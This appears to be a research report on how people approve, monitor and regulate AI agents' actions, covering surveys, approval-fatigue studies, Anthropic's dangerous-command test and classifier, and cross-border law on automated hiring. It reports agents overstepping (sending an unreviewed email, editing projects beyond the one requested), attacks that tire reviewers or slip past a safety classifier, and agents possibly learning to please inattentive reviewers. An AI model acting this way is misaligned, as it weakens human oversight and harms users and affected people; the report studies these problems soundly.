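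Trust in AI is also an ambiguous sign of how much human approval people want. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that roughly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. People who trust an agent may drop some approval requirements, but they may also give it more serious work, which creates more occasions for approval.

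Regional labels also make surveys hard to compare. Southeast Asians are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yet the Asian participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey had relatively low confidence in government institutions and more trust in AI companies. Both results can be right if the samples came from different parts of Asia, or if people trust a government to regulate AI but not to do much else.

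*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known cross-cultural study of machine ethics. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Preferences differed clearly by region. For example, the preference for sparing the young over the old was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. But participants could only choose who would die. They couldn't give the decision to a human, so the experiment didn't measure whether they thought a machine should be making it.

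### Who should give the approval

Cultures can also agree that a decision needs a human but disagree about which human. The clearest evidence comes from a study that predates AI agents, *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995). It reports interviews with 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The researchers described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should tell the patient. They also asked whether the doctor, the family or the patient should mainly decide whether to use life-prolonging machines.

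| View | European Americans | African Americans | Mexican Americans | Korean Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

Among Korean Americans, 57% wanted the family to decide, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family the diagnosis and prognosis, so the disagreement was mostly about the patient's role. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or religion did.

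An approval requirement that names "the patient" or "the user" as approver therefore favors individual over family decision-making. Suppose an agent manages an older woman's medical care and is about to confirm an operation. Most software would ask the account holder. If her family shares the view of most of the Korean American respondents, she might expect the agent to ask her children, and might not want to see the request at all. Making the agent ask more often wouldn't help, because every extra request would go to the wrong person.

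A doctor or developer still couldn't infer the right approver from someone's ethnicity. Assuming that all the Korean American respondents wanted the family to decide would have been wrong for 43% of them, and assuming that all the European Americans wanted the patient to decide would have been wrong for 35%. The respondents were also elderly and lived in one urban area, and their answers are more than thirty years old. Such norms can change faster than that. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys in which 90% of American doctors in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, while in 1979, 97% made a policy of telling them.

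### Does the law follow culture?

European law gives people some right to a human decision across most areas of life, but American law has no general equivalent. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) attributes this difference to political and cultural history. On this account, European lawmakers saw automated judgements about people as a threat to human dignity, and required human involvement to protect it. American lawmakers were more likely to see computers as fair and objective, so they tended to encourage full automation.

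The early statutes fit this account. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing judgements of human conduct on automated profiles, and public bodies and companies from relying on them alone. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive included a similar rule, which became Article 22 of the GDPR. In the United States, the rules under the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act accepted statistically sound credit scoring, which was expected to treat borrowers more evenly than a prejudiced loan officer would.

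Laws don't always match how much human control people want. They do in France, where the law is relatively strict and residents were among the least willing to delegate roles to AI in 2023. But the Chinese participants in the survey by Ge and colleagues cared less about control than either American group, even though China, unlike the United States, gives people a nationwide right to refuse some fully automated decisions.

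Legal borrowing explains this better. The 1995 directive obliged every EU member state to adopt the rule, whatever its traditions. China, Brazil and South Korea later wrote data protection laws when a European model was available, and all three included a version of it. Britain received the rule through the EU and loosened it a few years after leaving, without any obvious change in British culture. But borrowing can't explain why France adopted such a rule in the first place, and Jones's appeal to dignity is more persuasive there.

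Industry also influences the rules, particularly how strong they end up, as the objections about cost in Brazil and Colorado showed. By the 1970s, the United States had an established credit-scoring business, which would have borne much of the cost of a general right to a human decision. Business interests and a cultural faith in objective scores would both have pushed American law away from such a right, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which mattered more.

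The two legal systems also differ less than they first appear to. Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that American law is moving towards such a right, especially in criminal justice. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that law already regularly affects whether humans stay in automated systems. FINRA's approval rule for advertising is an American example, although it has nothing to do with dignity.

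Laws could also shape culture. People who have lived under Article 22 for years may have learned to expect a human to decide, so a match between a country's law and its opinion polls wouldn't show whether the law or the attitudes came first.

### What country averages hide

Variance estimates published by Yankouskaya and colleagues imply that lasting differences between people in the same country account for more than five times as much variation in willingness to delegate to AI as differences between countries. For example, women's willingness to delegate to the AI doctor was 14.5 percentage points lower than men's.

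The differences between countries may not be cultural either. Personal traits such as trust in online information accounted for about 28% of them. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that strict social norms or trust in institutions could explain some of the rest, but they didn't test any characteristics of the countries. Wealth is an obvious alternative explanation, since someone who lives hours from the nearest clinic is comparing an AI doctor with no doctor rather than with a human one. Economic mood may matter too. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that excitement about AI seemed to correlate with a country's economic outlook.

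Online surveys also tend to over-represent people who are urban, educated and comfortable with technology. In countries where fewer people are online, these respondents are probably less typical of the population, so the results could overstate public enthusiasm for AI.

Experience with AI also varies, and its effect on how much control people want isn't obvious. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI considered control slightly more important, although familiarity might be expected to have the opposite effect. Use of agents can differ even between similar cultures. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits*, 14% of Australians and 10% of New Zealanders said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. That gap could come from the products on sale or from chance, rather than from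 different ideas of the self.

Opinions also shift over time, which makes surveys from different years hard to compare. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports two Swiss survey waves, from before and after ChatGPT's release. Averaged across scenarios, the share of people who would accept an AI decision with human oversight fell from 30% to 26%. In the second wave, about 40% wanted only humans involved in high-impact decisions such as hiring and medical diagnosis. Someone who compared the first Swiss wave with a later survey from another country could mistake the effect of ChatGPT for a cultural difference.

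A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking users what they want. Blackhall and colleagues similarly advised doctors to ask patients whether they want to make decisions themselves or leave them to their family. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both the United States and India preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but wanted to tell the agent their preferences instead of having it infer them from their location or language.

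## How much do individuals differ in what they want to approve?

People in the same country can respond differently to the same request from the same agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Americans who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel planning. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, including seven that nobody had asked the agent to take. Thirty of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

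Other studies find a similar spread. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, mostly in Germany, about agents in cars. They generally wanted to keep control, but no level of autonomy was a clear favourite. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked about 200 people which personal data a future assistant could share with which apps. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses that study's data, few requests got the same answer from everyone. The same person might share their location for one purpose and withhold it for another.

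### Nine areas of life

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 uses of agents, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen use per area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4).

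| Area | Average automation wanted (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

The averages for all areas except mental health lie within half a point of each other. Answers within a single area varied much more. In personal finance, 18.7% wanted the AI to do none of the task and 17.0% wanted it to do everything. Some of this variation comes from people rating different uses within the same area.

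Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more automation, after adjusting for the task and the person's background. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before (0.16 points), wanted the AI to take the lead (0.20 per point) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once the model included the other factors. These are only associations, and people may partly infer their trust in an agent from how willing they are to use it.

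Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They describe a common preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

The figures are weaker evidence for this than the description suggests. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves, but the question didn't mention approval, so many people who would insist on it may not have thought to write it down. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about approval directly and found a much stronger preference for it.

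### Errors or overstepping?

People may also feel differently about approval once they have watched an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much their answers about approval varied.

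| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Standard deviation of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.27 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 1.39 |

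The students objected more to the agent acting without permission than to its errors. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 called this the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

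The agent hadn't disobeyed anyone, though, because its task was to write and send the email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still expected it to pause first, in case there was context to add or remove. The student had authorised an email but hadn't approved its text. A manager at the example company who tells the agent to "apologise to the customer" might feel the same way on finding that the apology admits fault.

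Students were least interested in approving the agent's work on the submission check, even though the researchers considered it the highest-stakes task. The agent only identified a file, so the student could still check it before handing anything in. Students were more interested in approving the email, which reached another person and couldn't be recalled.

The study can't fully separate the two complaints, because the email also had the lowest success rating. All the students also did the tasks in the same order. Most of the agent's work was good, so the study shows little about how students would react to a serious error.

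The students largely agreed about the email, although an average so close to the top of the scale leaves little room for variation. They disagreed more about the other tasks. An agent that asked before sending any email would have suited nearly all of them, but no single rule for planning a schedule would have suited them all.

### What software practitioners allow

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. They were more divided about riskier requests:

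- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.
- 23.4% would never let it delete files, and 69.2% were less likely to allow this than other actions.

Context mattered as much as the type of action. 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 67.3% were less willing if the request didn't fit the task. One interviewee asks the agent to explain why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. A rule that only requires agents to ask before deleting would leave out most of what these people consider.

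Respondents also differ in how they handle permission requests. They could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask every time. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

Some interviewees found that an agent could stay within its permissions and still do more than they wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Similarly, the students who gave an instruction to send an email had not necessarily approved its text.

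### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage data to see how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

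Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than checking safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already received enough help. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs longer without prompts.

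The experienced users were also an unusual group. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who used the product that much may have been comfortable with autonomy from the start.

Monitoring works fairly well for software because developers can test the code and usually undo a change. It would work badly when the example agent permanently deletes records, because they could be gone before anyone pressed stop. Anthropic argues against rules that require humans to approve every action. Its data partly support that view for coding, but they are a poor guide to job rejections, where there is no quick way to test whether the agent was right.

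### What a setting reveals

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so a new user who had never opened the settings would have looked like someone who wanted to approve each action. Since the default changed in August 2026, the same person on most paid plans would look happy to delegate, even though their preference hadn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users gradually adjusting the product to suit them.

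Convenience also affects which settings people choose. In June 2026, before the default changed, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. The option for this is called "dangerously skip permissions", so its users had some warning, and they may have decided that constant interruptions were worse than the risk. But someone who turns off 200 prompts a day might still want three of them, and no one could identify those three from the setting alone.

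Individual approvals are also hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. One of their interviewees described reading nothing when work was due in three hours. A system that learned from such approvals might accurately predict a user's next response but still be wrong about what the user wants.

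What people say in advance isn't fully reliable either. Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment, participants said which kinds of action the agent should never take. In the group that wrote its own rules, 56 such actions later came up for approval, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may have paid less attention.

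A company that wants to know its employees' preferences should therefore not rely on just one of these measures. It could ask them again after a month of real use, with no option preselected, and show them which of that month's actions each setting would have stopped.

### Letting users set their own limits

The spread of answers in these studies supports Singapore's suggestion that users could define some checkpoints themselves. People's choices also seem regular enough for software to predict. Wu and colleagues found that people made fairly consistent decisions about data within a given context. Their model predicted these decisions with 66.9% accuracy without data on a user's past choices, and with 85.1% accuracy overall. A product could therefore start with a common default and adapt it after a few answers. It would still get about one decision in seven wrong, which is tolerable for sharing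 a home city with a travel app but not for deleting a database.

However, choosing a limit is harder than it looks. Yan asked 35 people to write standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They blocked about 40% of the actions nobody had requested, compared with about 60% for the group that decided on every action individually. When unrequested actions went ahead, it was mostly because the person approved them when asked. The rule-writers still felt about as much in control as everyone else.

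The experiment lasted one simulated day, and its categories were broad. "Delete something" covered both an obvious piece of junk mail and an old work record, so "ask" was a sensible answer. Narrower rules, such as "ask before paying a new supplier", might work better. But the broad categories can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" where "never" would have blocked every unrequested look at private data without blocking anything useful in this scenario.

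### The rejected applicant

Better rules and software would not help the applicant whom the example agent is about to reject. Suppose two recruiters at the company use the same agent. One reviews every rejection before it goes out, while the other switched off the approval prompts after reviewing rejections for a month and finding nothing wrong. Whether a human considers the application now depends on which recruiter handles it. Both settings may accurately reflect the recruiters' attitudes to risk, but the applicant, who would bear most of the loss, had no say in either.

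The second recruiter's choice may be sensible from the company's point of view. Suppose 5% of rejections are wrong, a review catches half of those errors, and each review costs €5 of the recruiter's time. If another candidate is almost as good, a wrong rejection might cost the company only €50. Under the earlier expected-cost rule, a review then saves an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × €50 = €1.25, which is less than it costs. If the company also counts a €2,000 loss to the applicant, the average saving rises to about €51 and the review is worthwhile. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would change in the same way whenever most of the loss falls on the applicant.

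There is little evidence that users would correct for this on their own. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about. The answers were not reliably linked to how much automation respondents wanted, and the estimated effect was close to zero. Respondents may have expected the agent to treat those people well, so the result doesn't show that they were selfish. But if effects on friends and family made so little difference, a company can't assume that effects on a stranger, such as a job applicant, would make more.

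## What happens when people are asked to approve too much?

A reviewer has limited attention, so each extra approval request can make the others less useful. Suppose a manager at the example company reviews ten risky requests a day, which contain one error on average, and catches 80% of errors. The company then adds 90 routine requests a day, which together contain one error every ten days. If the extra load cuts the manager's catch rate to 30%, the manager reviews ten times as many requests but stops only 0.33 errors a day, down from 0.8.

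The catch rate q in the expected-cost rule, which compares q × p × L with the cost c of asking, therefore depends on how many other requests the reviewer gets. The full cost of a request includes the errors it causes the reviewer to miss elsewhere. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests increase, and finds that the benefit of review rises and then falls. This curve comes from a simulation and has not yet been fitted to real reviewers.

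Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, the company reported 93%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some requests, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

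To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had blocked.

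Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates for testers come from different people, and those who had already reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", not understood the commands, or not cared.

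The testers had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals. A developer protecting months of work would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also commissioned the test, and it sells the product that performed better. Still, the human catch rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the classifier's, and the setting alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

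Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

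Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that many people stop reading approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both problems.

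### The €400 payment with a less careful reviewer

The earlier calculation assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments to new suppliers. The table instead uses catch rates from three studies. Applying them to payments is only an illustration, because a finance manager checking an invoice is doing a very different job from a tester approving a command.

| Reviewers | Bad actions blocked | Average saving on a €400 payment at that rate |
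|---|---|---|
| Testers in the study by Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | €0.40 |
| All testers in the same study | 13.6% | €1.09 |
| Volunteers shown a short description by Hossain and colleagues | 45.0% | €3.60 |
| People who had to allow or deny every action in the experiment by Yan | 59.6% | €4.77 |
| Volunteers shown the consequences by Hossain and colleagues | 75.8% | €6.06 |
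| Original assumption | 80% | €6.40 |

At 13.6%, the benefit of asking falls from €6.40 to about €1.09, less than the €3 cost. Under the rule, the agent should ask only about payments above roughly €1,100. However, €3 is the cost of a proper check, and someone who clicks without reading spends only a few cents' worth of time. Asking might still be worth that smaller cost, but the company would get about a sixth of the protection it expected.

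The studies with higher catch rates also contained many more bad actions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests broke the user's instructions, as did seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Anthropic's study had a single dangerous prompt per session. People who have just seen several bad requests probably look harder for the next one. A company whose payments are 98% correct is closer to Anthropic's test, so it shouldn't assume an 80% catch rate without measuring.

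### Do laws that require human oversight work?

Critics raised this problem with human review before AI agents were common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Some policies restrict only decisions made solely by software, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer in name only. Others rely on officials' discretion or require "meaningful" oversight.

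Green presents evidence that people both trust software too much and overrule it at the wrong times. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and people still tend to defer to software after they receive training.

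He also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to a junior employee. For example, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity, but when critics objected, it called the output a mere "second opinion" subject to human review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses a similar worry that, under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for failures they can't realistically prevent.

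Later research on hiring supports Green. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice just as often when the system discriminated as when its developers had programmed it to be fair. A recruiter's approval may therefore do little to protect a job applicant whom the example agent has marked down unfairly. Correcting the agent may help more, since the fair system did reduce gender bias.

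Other evidence is more favourable to human oversight. Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the software's errors. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative website designs and found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. But people often avoided the manipulation by stopping the task before it was finished.

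Green's criticism probably applies to some kinds of judgement more than others. A judge can't know whether a defendant will reoffend, and a statistical model may well predict it better, but a user generally knows whether they wanted an old folder deleted. The criticism is therefore stronger for the job rejection than for the €400 payment, where the finance manager can phone the supplier.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and get public approval before using it. This could stop a bad recruitment system before it rejects anyone. It wouldn't give an individual applicant a human decision, which some people value for reasons other than accuracy.

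### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents also erodes the skills it requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A recruiter who has spent a year approving an agent's rankings has read fewer applications, and may find it harder to recognise a good candidate whom the agent ranked low.

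If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may also train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of decline. Much of the evidence for lost skills also comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues themselves present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

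### Fewer and clearer requests

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people read the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote their own rules received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison isn't exact, because the rules determined which actions the first group saw. Even 18 prompts is far fewer than the dozens or hundreds that Anthropic says developers may face each day, so the experiment provides little evidence about severe fatigue.

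The evidence for clearer prompts is stronger. Hossain and colleagues found that the most informative screen more than halved approvals of forbidden requests compared with the plainest one, but doubled the time per decision. At those speeds, someone with 200 requests a day would spend nearly two hours on them instead of just under one. A company can probably use clear explanations only if it also asks less often. But Wang and colleagues found that the most common prompts in current products, those for individual commands, give the least information.

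Warning people about the risks is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that most were very worried about leaks and unsafe commands, but those who knew of more incidents didn't approve actions more carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more than others did for six of seven action types.

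A company can also make waiting less disruptive, so that people feel less pressure to approve. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The example agent could keep sending delivery notices while it waits for a decision on deleting customer records.

### Approving a plan

A person can approve a plan before the agent starts instead of approving each step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they were involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but there was no similar improvement in how well people corrected those actions once they were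 visible. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' opinions.

Plans therefore seem to work mainly by preventing problems. If the example agent's plan for tidying the customer database includes "permanently delete records older than seven years", a manager can remove that line before the agent starts. The manager also makes one decision about the whole task instead of 40 about individual commands.

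Approving a plan doesn't protect people from harms the plan leaves out. In the invoice attack that Hossain and colleagues describe, the plan might have read "send the auditor a summary", which is what the user wanted, but the harm came from the file's contents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A sensible compromise is to have people approve the plan, then require approval again if the agent departs from it or reaches an irreversible step.

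### Checking the reviewers

Singapore's framework already advises companies to track rejection rates and response times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. These measures are useful as warnings but make poor targets, because reviewers who are required to reject, say, 5% of requests can reach that figure by rejecting good ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

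Planted errors, like the dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers, measure q more directly, but reliable figures take time. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate of about 56% to 94%, and at one planted error a week, 20 would take nearly five months. Pooling results across a team is faster but can hide one person who has stopped reading.

Regulators could demand similar evidence. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that test whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require such experiments, because oversight works in some settings and fails in others. The experiments would cost more than a checklist and need people trained in experimental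 methods, but a process could pass a checklist even if its reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions.

### Letting software screen the requests

Automated screening has the best results so far for catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of them, and adding the human decisions would have raised that number only to 943. This is a strong argument against asking a person about every command in routine coding.

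The classifier missed 17% of real cases of overstepping in Anthropic's earlier tests. The safety organisation Apollo Research also found synthetic attacks that got past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Screening also leaves people with only the unusual cases. They may have more attention for each one but know less about what the agent has been doing. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row and then hands decisions to the user, the user has to step in partway through a task they weren't following and work out what went wrong.

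### Who has the authority?

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the classifier as a model that reviews actions "instead of you". Critics can accept that it catches more errors and still object to this, because approval authorises an action as well as checking it for errors. The students in the earlier study who wanted to see their email before the agent sent it cared more about making the decision themselves than about catching mistakes. With a classifier, software decides whether a user's earlier words counted as permission, and by default it follows rules that Anthropic wrote.

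Defenders of auto mode can answer that users remain free to delegate, much as a manager can let a deputy sign routine orders. Users can still add rules, return to manual approval or stop the agent. Someone who approves nearly everything without reading it also isn't exercising much authority. This argument is good for people who chose auto mode knowing what it does, but weaker for those who have it only because the default changed.

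The test with 1,053 people can't settle this disagreement, because it measured only whether someone stopped a dangerous command. For a developer's own files, catching more errors may well be worth giving up some control. For the apology, the company needs the agreement of someone entitled to accept liability, which even a perfectly accurate classifier can't provide. In the job applicant's case, a classifier could correctly judge whether the company authorised the rejection without anyone considering whether the rejection was fair.

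## Whose rule should prevail when they conflict?

Suppose the example company has its head office in Singapore and its agent runs on an American model. In February 2027 the agent rejects three job applicants, one each living in Paris, Denver and Shanghai, and no recruiter reads their applications. All three places have laws about such decisions, but each applicant can rely on the local law only if it applies to a company in Singapore.

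### Which laws reach the company?

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to companies that process personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. A Paris office with one permanent employee could be enough. If an AI agent helped that office hire, the GDPR would apply even if the agent ran on computers in Singapore. A company without an establishment in the EU is covered only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

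Recruitment fits neither description well. In an example from the EU's data protection authorities, the GDPR doesn't apply to a Monaco company that processes the salaries of staff living in France and Italy, because managing staff isn't offering them a service. By that reasoning, a Parisian who applied for a job in Singapore might have no rights under the GDPR. That could change if the agent also searched the applicant's social media posts, which looks more like monitoring.

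Under Article 2, the AI Act covers deployers outside the EU when someone in the EU uses the system's output. A manager in Paris who works from the agent's ranking clearly uses that output. If only recruiters in Singapore see the ranking, and only a rejection email reaches Paris, lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act applies. The answer will matter more from December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems begin.

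Colorado's Act protects job applicants who live in the state, so the Denver applicant qualifies wherever the job is. It also protects people elsewhere when a company evaluates them for opportunities in Colorado, such as a Parisian applying for a job in Denver. But the company must also be "doing business in Colorado", which the Act doesn't define. A company with staff or customers there would probably meet this condition, but one that had only received a single application from Denver might not.

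Even if the Act applies, the attorney general can't enforce it yet. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the court order in xAI's case temporarily bars investigations as well as penalties.

Article 3 of China's Personal Information Protection Law covers companies abroad that offer products or services to people in China, or that analyse or assess their behaviour. "Assess" fits recruitment better than the GDPR's "monitor", because an agent that scores a career history is assessing what someone has done. The company could argue that a CV describes qualifications, not behaviour, but the Shanghai applicant has a reasonable claim.

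If the company has offices in all three cities, every applicant can rely on a local law. If it has no office in any of them, the Paris applicant may be the least likely to benefit from their local law, even though it is the strictest.

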